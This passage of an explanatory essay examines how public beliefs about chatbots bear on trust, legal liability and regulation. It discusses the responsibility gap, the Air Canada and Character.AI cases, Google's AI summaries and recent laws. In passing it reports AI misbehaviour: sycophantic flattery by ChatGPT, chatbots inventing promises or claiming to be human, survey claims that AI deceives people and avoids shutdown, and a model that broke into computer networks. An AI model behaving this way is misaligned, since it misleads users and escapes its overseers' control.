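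*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active lesson. For about 15 minutes, one group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated example answers and chose between replies to earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular reason or book a featured hotel. They knew that the payments were not real.

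The lesson led to a 42% drop in the odds that the chatbot would persuade a participant, which was only just statistically significant. Odds are not the same as the share of people persuaded. If the chatbot had persuaded half of the comparison group, this drop would mean it persuaded about 37% of those who took the lesson.

People who took the lesson also rated their knowledge of AI more highly, but neither this nor their stated trust explained why they were harder to persuade. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. Fan and colleagues' lesson included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, which may have reduced persuasion more than the explanation of training did. The lesson also made all the chatbots less persuasive, including the one raising money for children.

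A much shorter warning had a clearer effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' beliefs by about 48%, without significantly lowering their trust in generative AI. It didn't explain how models learn, but it did tell participants that someone might be steering the chatbot. This is the sound part of the hidden-controller theory, and it was true in this experiment.

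Warnings don't always work so well. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments in which people sorted shapes with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. A specific warning about slanted arguments may help more than a general call for scepticism because it tells people what to look for. This is a guess, because the two kinds of warning were tested on very different tasks.

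Other training has had some success. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of 116 middle-school students, a brief AI literacy workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model during a science task. The researchers had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how a chatbot repeats its user's mistakes back as advice. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot copy users' wrong rankings less directly, but users' errors still carried over into its advice.

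Knowing more about AI can even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and people who knew more about AI overestimated the most.

### When trust counts against the user

Jake Moffatt won damages from Air Canada partly because the tribunal found it reasonable for him to rely on the chatbot. A company in a later case could argue that the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer, because everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes or because a notice under the chat window said so. This would add to the blame users already receive.

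Experiments give only limited support for the assumption that people who know a chatbot may be wrong can be expected to avoid relying on it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. People with access to the model answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without it. Paying people for correct answers raised the score of those with access only to 16%. If people still accept bad answers when they are paid to be right, a customer who accepts one while buying a lamp is not unusually careless.

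Education could weaken the customer's case, because someone who has taken a course on how chatbots work will find it harder to claim they didn't know one could invent a refund policy. Yet students who read Puppart and Aru's explanation followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who had not. A tribunal that treated such a lesson as proof that the customer should have known better would be assuming an effect on behaviour that the experiment did not find.

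## Whether anyone must have designed a behaviour to answer for it

A company accused over its chatbot's words can also defend itself without criticising the customer, by arguing that nobody wrote, wanted or foresaw the false promise, so nobody should have to answer for it. On the training account, the premise is often true. For more than twenty years, philosophers have debated whether the conclusion follows, and courts have begun to face versions of the argument.

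### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. He starts with ordinary objects, for which responsibility goes to whoever had control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that morning. The argument can be set out in three steps:

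1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular acts.
3. So it is not fair to blame anyone for those acts.

Matthias calls cases where this happens the responsibility gap. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the gap in both morality and law. For most of the paper he treats moral blame and legal liability together.

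The argument fits chatbots well in that nobody can work out how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of weights. It fits them less well than the lift when it comes to learning after release. The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, so the machine that causes the trouble is no longer the one the manufacturer tested. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after release, so its developer can test the same model that customers will use, though not every conversation they will have with it.

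### Control over what, and knowledge of what

Nobody at the lamp shop could have known that the chatbot would promise a refund to this customer on this day. Critics of Matthias can accept this and still deny that blame requires such detailed control. It may be enough to control the conditions and the decision to sell, as a cheesemaker does without controlling each of the bacteria.

Developers and deployers both make decisions of that kind. Lin points out that the same pretrained model can become very different systems depending on how a company further trains the model and what the company builds around it. Companies therefore have a good deal of control over how a system behaves, even if they don't control any particular sentence it produces.

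Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is most of what his critics need to make their case. A customer can blame the lamp shop without thinking that anyone there chose the sentence, because the complaint may be that the shop let an untested chatbot answer questions about returns.

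Knowledge raises the same issue. In another footnote, Matthias considers someone who knows that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He says this doesn't help in deciding who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. That seems too quick. If the lamp shop knows that its chatbot makes a false promise in 3% of conversations about returns, it can honour those promises, pass such questions to an employee, or switch the chatbot off. Although the percentage doesn't explain why the chatbot made a particular false promise, it is very useful for judging the shop's decision to keep it running.

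These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. Suppose the shop held a thousand test conversations, found no false promises, and checked its logs every week, but the chatbot still misled someone. Then perhaps nobody is to blame. Such cases existed long before learning machines. Matthias's example is a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, through no fault of its operator. Society absorbs losses like that through taxes and insurance. But when a chatbot misleads a customer, the customer bears the loss unless somebody else has to pay, so the absence of blame doesn't settle who should bear it.

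### A novel, a video game and a chatbot

Responsibility is harder to assign for companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, than for the lamp shop's chatbot, because the user helps to write the conversation. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that the makers of companion chatbots can still be morally responsible for harm.

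They treat these conversations as make-believe. Users can know that a character isn't real and still be moved by it, as readers of novels are. But the creators of novels, video games and chatbots differ in how much control they have. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel that people later linked to suicides among young men, but he could not alter the copies already sold or watch anyone reading them. A video game developer sets the rules and can correct the game after release. A chatbot company has the least control over the words, since each user steers the story, but it can monitor conversations as they happen and change the product at any time.

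Voinea and colleagues argue that having less control over a chatbot's words does not make a company less responsible. They propose a modest standard, a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. A company can't predict which users will become attached to a chatbot, but it can foresee that some will, especially if the chatbot remembers past conversations, says that it missed the user, and appears in a window that looks like a messaging app. It can also intervene. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role play.

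According to the paper's abstract, companies "are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm", which is more than the argument supports. The conclusion limits the claim to certain harms and makes responsibility depend on whether the company took reasonable steps against risks it could manage. Even this narrower claim relies heavily on monitoring, which by the paper's own account can miss sarcasm and context. Closely monitoring intimate conversations also obviously intrudes on privacy.

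Voinea and colleagues also consider that a company may have to withdraw a companion chatbot if it keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to prevent it. Matthias thought withdrawal unrealistic, but he had in mind tasks such as automated medical diagnosis where no doctor is available. It is much easier to imagine doing without a companion chatbot.

### Ways of making someone pay

Liability does not always require blame. Four legal ideas cover most cases. To illustrate them, suppose the lamp shop's chatbot recommends a bulb that is too powerful for a customer's lamp, and the lamp catches fire.

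| Legal idea | What the claimant has to show | How it might apply to the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss | The shop never tested the chatbot's advice about bulbs |
| Design defect | The product's design made it unreasonably dangerous | The chatbot recommends bulbs without checking the lamp's maximum wattage |
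| Strict product liability | A defective product caused the harm, however careful its maker was | The developer tested thoroughly, but the product was still defective |
| Employer's liability | An employee did wrong in the course of their work, however careful the employer was | A human assistant carelessly recommends the same bulb |

Design defects and strict liability often appear in the same claim, because a design defect is a kind of fault in a product and strict liability is a rule about who pays for one. Strict liability is the most direct answer to Matthias, because it applies regardless of what the maker knew. The usual justification is that the maker profits from the product, can spread the cost of accidents through its prices, and is in the best position to make the product safer. But the claimant still has to prove a defect. Product liability also deals mainly with injury and damage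 to property, so it would help with the fire but not with the refund.

An employer's liability for its staff seems the closest legal model for a chatbot that serves customers. In *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and a company whose human agent signs a contract is bound by it. Excusing the company when a machine does the same work would, they argue, be "a massive handout" and give it a reason to replace its staff with machines.

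The comparison isn't exact, because an employer normally pays for something an employee did wrong, and a chatbot can't owe anyone a duty of care. Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether the same words would have been careless coming from a human employee, which wouldn't require knowing how the model produced them. The lamp customer might not even need to show carelessness. If the shop's chatbot promised a refund before the sale, the customer could argue that the promise became part of the contract.

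### The airline that disowned its chatbot

After its chatbot made a false statement about bereavement fares, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, said the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission".

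People often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, as Schneier and Sanders do, but in the decision it is Rivers's paraphrase. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a company tried to use something like the mind theory in its defence. The airline, which sent an employee to represent it, may just have argued its case badly. Its stated position would have been equally strange if applied to human staff, since companies ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers.

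Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the cause of its error did not affect the outcome. This is slightly surprising, because negligence is supposed to depend on whether the defendant took care. The airline lost because it could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. For a company that offers no evidence, this comes close to strict liability. A company with good test records might do better, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

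### Character.AI and the design of a character

The American case *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a much graver harm. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters played by chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later licensed its model.

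The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, an order issued by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on 21 May 2025. The court decided only which claims could go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the order did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service and that product liability did not apply. The court found that ideas and expressions are not products, so Garcia could not claim that the characters' words were themselves defective. But it treated the app as a product where her claims arose from its design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate people by using hesitations such as "Uhm" and showing dots as if they were typing. According to the court, the harmful conversations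 were possible only because of these alleged defects.

How the behaviour arose therefore mattered, but Garcia did not have to show that anyone wrote the messages her son received. She had to identify choices that people had made, and somebody at the company must have decided to show the dots. She also alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, which is harder to classify. Such claims could come from a prompt, a description that a user wrote, or training on human conversation, and it is hard to say whether they belong to the app's design or its expression.

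For the negligence claim, the court relied on much the same conditions as Voinea and colleagues. It reasoned that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, so they owed a duty to reduce it or take precautions. Strict liability did not require the companies to have known of a defect, but the claim that Google had aided Character Technologies required actual knowledge. Garcia tried to show that knowledge with Google's internal research on the dangers of an earlier model.

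The training account even worked against the companies on one point. They argued that the characters' output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. The court was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech so early in the case. It drew on a question that the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised about social networks, which was whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company leaves the decision to a language model. A company will find it harder to defend a chatbot's words as a person's expression if it also says that nobody chose them.

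The case ended without a decision on whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Lawyers still cite the court's earlier order, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as a sign that American courts are extending to chatbots the design-based reasoning they had applied to social media.

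### Whose words are Google's summaries?

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publishing company and the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written summary at the top of the page. It linked the publisher to subscription traps, unexpected invoices and frequent name changes. The publisher said the system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed the company's name.

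The publisher and a related company sought an injunction against Google, and the Munich Regional Court I granted most of it on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). Google must not repeat the claims listed in the order, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google's defence resembled the lookup-and-rules theory. Google said that its search engine automatically displayed other people's information, which it did not adopt as its own. If so, Google would be liable only after someone had told it of an obvious violation. The argument is strong for a list of links, but the court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so the protections for search engines and hosting companies did not apply.

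PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports three reasons from the written judgment: the summaries were worded differently from their sources, they contained claims that appeared in none of those sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims of machine-made falsehoods without a remedy. Schneier and Sanders report that the court also rejected the argument that users can check the sources themselves.

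The only thing about the text's origin that affected the outcome was that Google's system had composed it instead of displaying someone else's. It made no difference whether the error came from the search, the weights or chance. The judges also did not have to find anyone at Google blameworthy, because German law allows an injunction against a continuing violation of this kind without proof of fault. A claim for damages would normally require intent or negligence.

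*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual. That theory may not last. Google has appealed against the Munich decision, and on 1 June a Berlin court refused an injunction to a perfume company that objected to AI-generated content about imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to The Decoder, the judges regarded AI summaries as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability. The Berlin dispute was about trademarks and competition, not false accusations, so the Munich and Berlin rulings could both be right on their facts.

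Much depends on the result, because Google's system makes mistakes constantly. Schneier and Sanders combine an error rate of about 10% with more than five trillion searches a year to calculate that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Even at a small fraction of that rate, Google can be certain that it will publish falsehoods tomorrow, though it cannot predict which ones. Matthias's argument would excuse Google from blame for each error separately, however many there were.

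### Three new laws

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out the simplest form of the excuse. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the more serious half of Matthias's argument.

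The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones remain under the 1985 rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer may therefore have to answer for the kind of learning that, in Matthias's example, frees the lift's manufacturer from responsibility.

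The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as the lamp customer's refund. A manufacturer is also generally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence has been weaker for emergent misalignment since researchers published the effect in 2025.

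Colorado has taken a different approach to discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 law on automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination law, the law divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Who pays could therefore depend on where the bias came from, with the training data pointing to the developer and the way a company set the system up pointing to the deployer.

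Dividing fault can help or hurt the claimant, depending on the state's other rules. Suppose the fire does $10,000 of damage, and a jury gives the developer 60% of the fault, the shop 30% and the customer 10%. Under proportionate liability, the developer owes $6,000 and the shop $3,000, so a customer who can't collect from the developer loses most of the money. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $9,000 from either company and leave them to argue about whose part of the system failed. Under contributory negligence, which a few places still use, the customer gets nothing because he was partly at fault.

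That last rule makes it especially costly for victims when jurors shift an AI's share of the blame onto them, as some of the mock jurors did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow remedy, making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. They also note that developers and deployers can agree by contract how to share the cost, while customers have no chance to do so.

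### When the origin has to come out

A claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to say what was wrong with the design. American courts commonly ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A claimant can often meet the first test with the chatbot's words alone, but needs some idea of the cause to meet the second. If the bulb recommendation came from an outdated product page, a better search system would have been an alternative design. If it came from the model's weights, the alternative might be different training, or a filter that blocks advice about wattage. A claimant who names the wrong part may fail to show that the proposed change would have prevented the fire.

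Whether a shop could have foreseen a chatbot's behaviour also depends partly on where the behaviour came from. A shop that leaves an old returns page online should expect its chatbot to repeat it. The shop has less reason to expect odd behaviour produced by the developer's training, unless the developer warned the shop or the shop's own tests revealed it. The same reply could therefore make the shop negligent in one case and not in the other.

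Punitive damages, which some courts add to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim, depend even more on what people knew and intended. Florida, for instance, allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A claimant who could prove the hidden-controller theory would therefore stand to gain a great deal of money. An instruction to promise refunds that the shop never meant to pay would be strong evidence of intentional misconduct, but the same promise arising unexpectedly from training would not. Some companies fall between these cases because they discussed a risk and released the product anyway, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o. Such discussions help show that a harm was foreseeable, but they don't by themselves show gross negligence.

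The companies hold most of the evidence for all this. A court can order a defendant to hand it over, but a small claim rarely justifies the expense, and the lamp shop may not have the developer's records. Garcia's case settled, so no trial made Character Technologies' records public.

Judges can keep a company from benefiting when it withholds evidence. In the Air Canada case, the airline provided no proof of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. He used this reasoning only for the price, but a court could apply it to a chatbot's test results. Similarly, under the European directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity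 makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, which gives a company that understands its chatbot's behaviour a reason to explain it.

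## What regulation people ask for, and which beliefs it rests on

Regulators can act before a chatbot harms someone, without waiting for a lawsuit, and most Americans want them to do more. In the Searchlight Institute's poll of August 2025, 67% of adults worried more that the government would do too little about AI's dangers, while 12% worried more that it would do too much, and 62% wanted AI progress to continue with safety testing.

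The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two later surveys, of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. In the first survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in the second 68% did, a rise small enough to be chance. In the second survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought so, as did 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 63% of heavy users.

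These people may have been thinking of something other than chatbots. In the summer survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. Opposition to new data centres nearby had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Someone can want more regulation for any of these reasons without having thought about how a chatbot produces a reply.

### Does the demand depend on the theory?

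None of these polls breaks down demand for regulation by people's beliefs about how chatbots work. Annenberg did not ask about those beliefs. Searchlight asked the same 2,301 people about both their beliefs and regulation and released the data, but nobody seems to have published the comparison. Any link between what people believe about chatbots and the regulation they want is therefore an inference.

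Only 28% of Searchlight's respondents chose word prediction as the explanation of how ChatGPT answers, while 67% worried about too little government action. At least 39% of the sample therefore had that worry without choosing that explanation, so people can want regulation without believing that ChatGPT works by predicting words.

They don't seem to need it to want specific remedies either. In the same week as Searchlight's poll, the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) gave 1,202 Americans arguments for and against several proposals. PPC's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before release, 78% wanted government audits, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government how they trained their AI. These proposals covered only programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as healthcare and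 banking. PPC had compared its approach to the testing of new drugs, which most people support without knowing how the drugs work.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults, comes closest to breaking down views on regulation by belief. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The pollsters scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. People with high scores were more likely to support strong regulation. Those with low scores also tended to support it, but 39% of them supported unrestricted development too, and technology companies were their first choice to decide how advanced AI develops.

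Knowing what AI can do is different from knowing how it works. The score is also partly circular, because the pollsters counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes that has an obvious reason to want stricter rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. Proposals that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. The question about unpredictability concerned AI's consequences for society, so it doesn't measure belief in the training account. Trust in technology firms had no significant link with support for regulation, which counts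 a little against the idea that people want regulation because they distrust companies. This is only weak evidence about the hidden-controller theory, since people can distrust a company without thinking that it dictates a chatbot's replies.

### A remedy for each theory

The four theories suggest different remedies, though the people who hold them may not ask for those remedies. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is a useful test because nobody wrote it and probably nobody wanted it.

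Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers or follows written rules would want the company to correct its data or publish its rules. Correcting the data works if the lamp shop's chatbot has been reading an outdated returns page, but it would not have stopped the flattery, which did not come from a faulty page. OpenAI's chatbot flattered users even though the company had already published rules that discouraged flattery. Publishing rules still has some value, since it lets users show that a chatbot is not behaving as its maker promised.

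The hidden-controller theory supports requiring companies to disclose their instructions to chatbots and banning them from imposing a bias. Disclosure would expose an instruction like the one that made Grok talk about "white genocide", if the published record was complete. Publishing ChatGPT's system prompt would have revealed much less about its flattery, which came mainly from how training rewarded replies. A ban on deliberate bias would not have covered the flattery either, since OpenAI could say it was unintended.

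People who see a mind in the chatbot might want the law to restrain it, like a dangerous person, or protect it, like an animal. Some restraints work whether or not the chatbot has a mind. If the lamp shop's chatbot needs an employee's approval to pay out more than $50, it can't give away much money. But limits like this would not stop it from flattering or misleading customers.

Laws that protect AI could also stop developers from fixing a faulty model. OpenAI dealt with the flattery by withdrawing the updated model, and a law against switching models off or retraining them might have prevented that. Such a law could still be justified if models can suffer, but it would not help their users. Lin thinks that treating language models as near-persons leads to premature debates about their rights, and would prefer regulators to examine training data, the aims of post-training, tools, memory and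 default prompts.

The belief that training explains how chatbots behave supports requiring tests before release, monitoring, incident reports and records of training choices. These measures suit the flattery case best, but tests find only the problems someone thinks to test for. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and in 2024 hardly anyone would have thought to test for emergent misalignment.

Tests also miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a hundred trial conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A company would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance. Monitoring can find such failures later, but only after the advice has reached someone, and it somewhat reduces users' privacy. Incident reports let other companies look for the same fault in their own models. Records of training choices don't prevent failures by themselves,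 but without them OpenAI would have struggled to connect the flattery with training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and requires them to be truthful and neutral. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

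This wording is close to the hidden-controller theory. A developer breaks the rule only if it meant to encode the judgment and kept it out of the user's sight. The order lets companies comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. Its first example is a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because Google had supposedly trained it to put diversity before accuracy. That explanation is partly right, since Google chose the general aim but not those particular pictures.

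A ban on intentional bias does little to prevent a slant that nobody chose. If neither xAI nor OpenAI intended the lopsided choices of candidates that their models made for Convovo, neither company broke the ban. An agency might rely on the order's more general demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which does not mention intent, but the order does not make clear how that demand fits with the ban.

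There is a good case for requiring intent before punishing anyone. A company that breaks the terms and fails to fix the breach in time can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model, which would be harsh if nobody at the company had wanted the slant or known about it. The order also tells officials to allow for technical limitations, and it requires truthful answers whatever the developer intended.

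The guidance that followed depends less on intent. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, repeats the ban but tells agencies to ask for a way to report biased replies and for information about each model, usually including its training, known risks and test scores. Agencies may also ask for more, including details of post-training, system prompts and filters, and the results of bias tests. One kind of bias test compares replies to paired political prompts, which can reveal a slant whether or not anyone put it there. A tester might ask for the case against a Democratic tax plan, then for the case against a Republican one.

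Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that companies run these tests on their own models and can receive the complaints themselves. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also notes that in March 2026 the government was still expanding its use of Grok, despite a formal complaint that it was neither objective nor neutral. Grok has the best-documented history of political instructions, so one would expect officials worried about hidden control to start with it. However, the public can't see how the government's version differs from the one on X.

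A later draft tries to cover both intended and unintended bias. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, opened for comment until 3 August 2026. The clause would forbid contractors to intentionally embed partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. This list identifies the possible sources of slant much better than the order's phrase "built into AI models". Contractors would also have seven days to report any change that they found had materially increased bias, whatever its cause. The government could run its own tests and keep the questions secret, making it harder for companies to train models to pass them.

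### Missouri asks who coached the chatbots

Two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey (2025), wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A non-profit organisation had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three of the chatbots had put Trump last. The letter to Microsoft listed its chatbot, Copilot, among the three, but Bailey's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

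The letter to Microsoft combines two folk theories. Bailey wrote that the public is supposed to believe that chatbots "simply ferret out facts from the vast worldwide web", and argued that the evidence contradicts this. He then asked whether Microsoft had a policy to "design or coach" its algorithms against people with particular political views, and demanded documents about any attempt to produce a "deliberately curated response". Someone who thinks a chatbot ought to return facts will naturally suspect interference when it returns something else.

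If the training account is right, there may be no such documents. A model can rank the presidents in whatever way its training has made likely, so Microsoft could search every file and find no decision about Trump and antisemitism. The ranking might also change if someone asked again. The question asks for a judgement, so there is no correct ranking for a chatbot to look up. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes Bailey as complaining, in effect, that companies do not censor their models enough when the subject is Trump.

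The letters are easier to defend as consumer protection. Bailey relied on a Missouri law against false advertising and deception. A company that sells its chatbot as neutral while knowing it is biased may be misleading customers, whatever caused the bias. Bailey also asked whether Microsoft had reason to believe that its algorithms "in practice" disfavour people for their politics. That question does not assume intent, and Microsoft could answer it by testing.

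Missouri has since joined a complaint about AI that does not depend on anyone's motives. In August 2026, Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, and 14 others signed a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) after an experimental model had broken into several computer networks. They faulted OpenAI for lacking reasonable controls and oversight, and asked it to keep its records of tests, warnings and earlier incidents, which a company can have even for behaviour it never wanted.

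### Publishers' rules for authors

Lin finds folk theories in the AI policies of academic publishers too. SAGE, for example, warns authors that language models could reproduce chunks of existing text without citing it, and the Association for Psychological Science has a similar warning. Models do reproduce text this way, but Lin thinks the emphasis encourages people to see a model as a lookup table. More often, a model paraphrases someone's work without credit or borrows the structure of an argument. Software that searches for matching passages could easily miss both.

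Both publishers also warn that some models have no information from after their training text ends. Lin objects that this need not limit a chatbot with a search tool. In one test, retrieval improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49%. Both policies state that AI cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin would replace this broad claim about minds with rules about how reliably a system performs particular tasks.

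The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running an AI tool will probably have access to whatever authors enter. Lin considers this too general, because products differ in what they store and who can see it. Still, until they have checked, authors would be wise to assume that the organisation running a chatbot can see any confidential manuscript they paste into it.

Publishers can fairly reply that they are writing short rules for busy authors, and that they hedge most of their warnings with "could", "some" or "might". Lin agrees with much of what publishers ask for, including disclosing AI use, verifying citations and protecting confidential material. An author who looks up every citation will catch an invented one without knowing how the model produced it.

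The policies show little sign of changing what authors do. Lin cites an analysis that found about 70% of journals had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. Authors rarely disclosed using AI, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one. Correcting the theory in these policies might not help much, since authors can ignore an accurate policy too.

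### Good remedies from bad theories

Checking citations, holding trial conversations and testing paired political prompts all examine what a chatbot produces, so they work whatever people believe about chatbots. Correcting a database or publishing a system prompt helps only if the fault lies in the database or prompt. A person can therefore believe that ChatGPT copies its answers from a database and still be right to want safety tests.

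Experts can also base a good remedy on a doubtful theory. Hickok writes that language models "simply reflect existing language patterns in the training dataset" and have no mechanism for determining facts. This is close to the belief that chatbots are "just autocomplete", and it leaves out how much search tools can improve accuracy. But Hickok's proposal for independent testing would be just as sensible if models were excellent at finding facts.

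A wrong theory does more damage when it leads people to stop investigating. If officials assume that every slant comes from an instruction, they will accept a harmless system prompt as proof that a company's chatbot is neutral, even if the slant is in the model's weights. A shop manager who assumes that every false answer comes from an error on a page will correct the page and close the complaint without asking the chatbot again.

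Rules that depend on intent can also discourage companies from testing their models for political slant. A company that finds a slant and sells the model anyway may appear to have chosen it, while one that never tests can honestly say it did not know. The GSA's seven-day reporting rule has the same weakness, because the seven days start only when a contractor identifies the change. The government's secret tests would give companies less reason to avoid testing, since officials could find the slant themselves.
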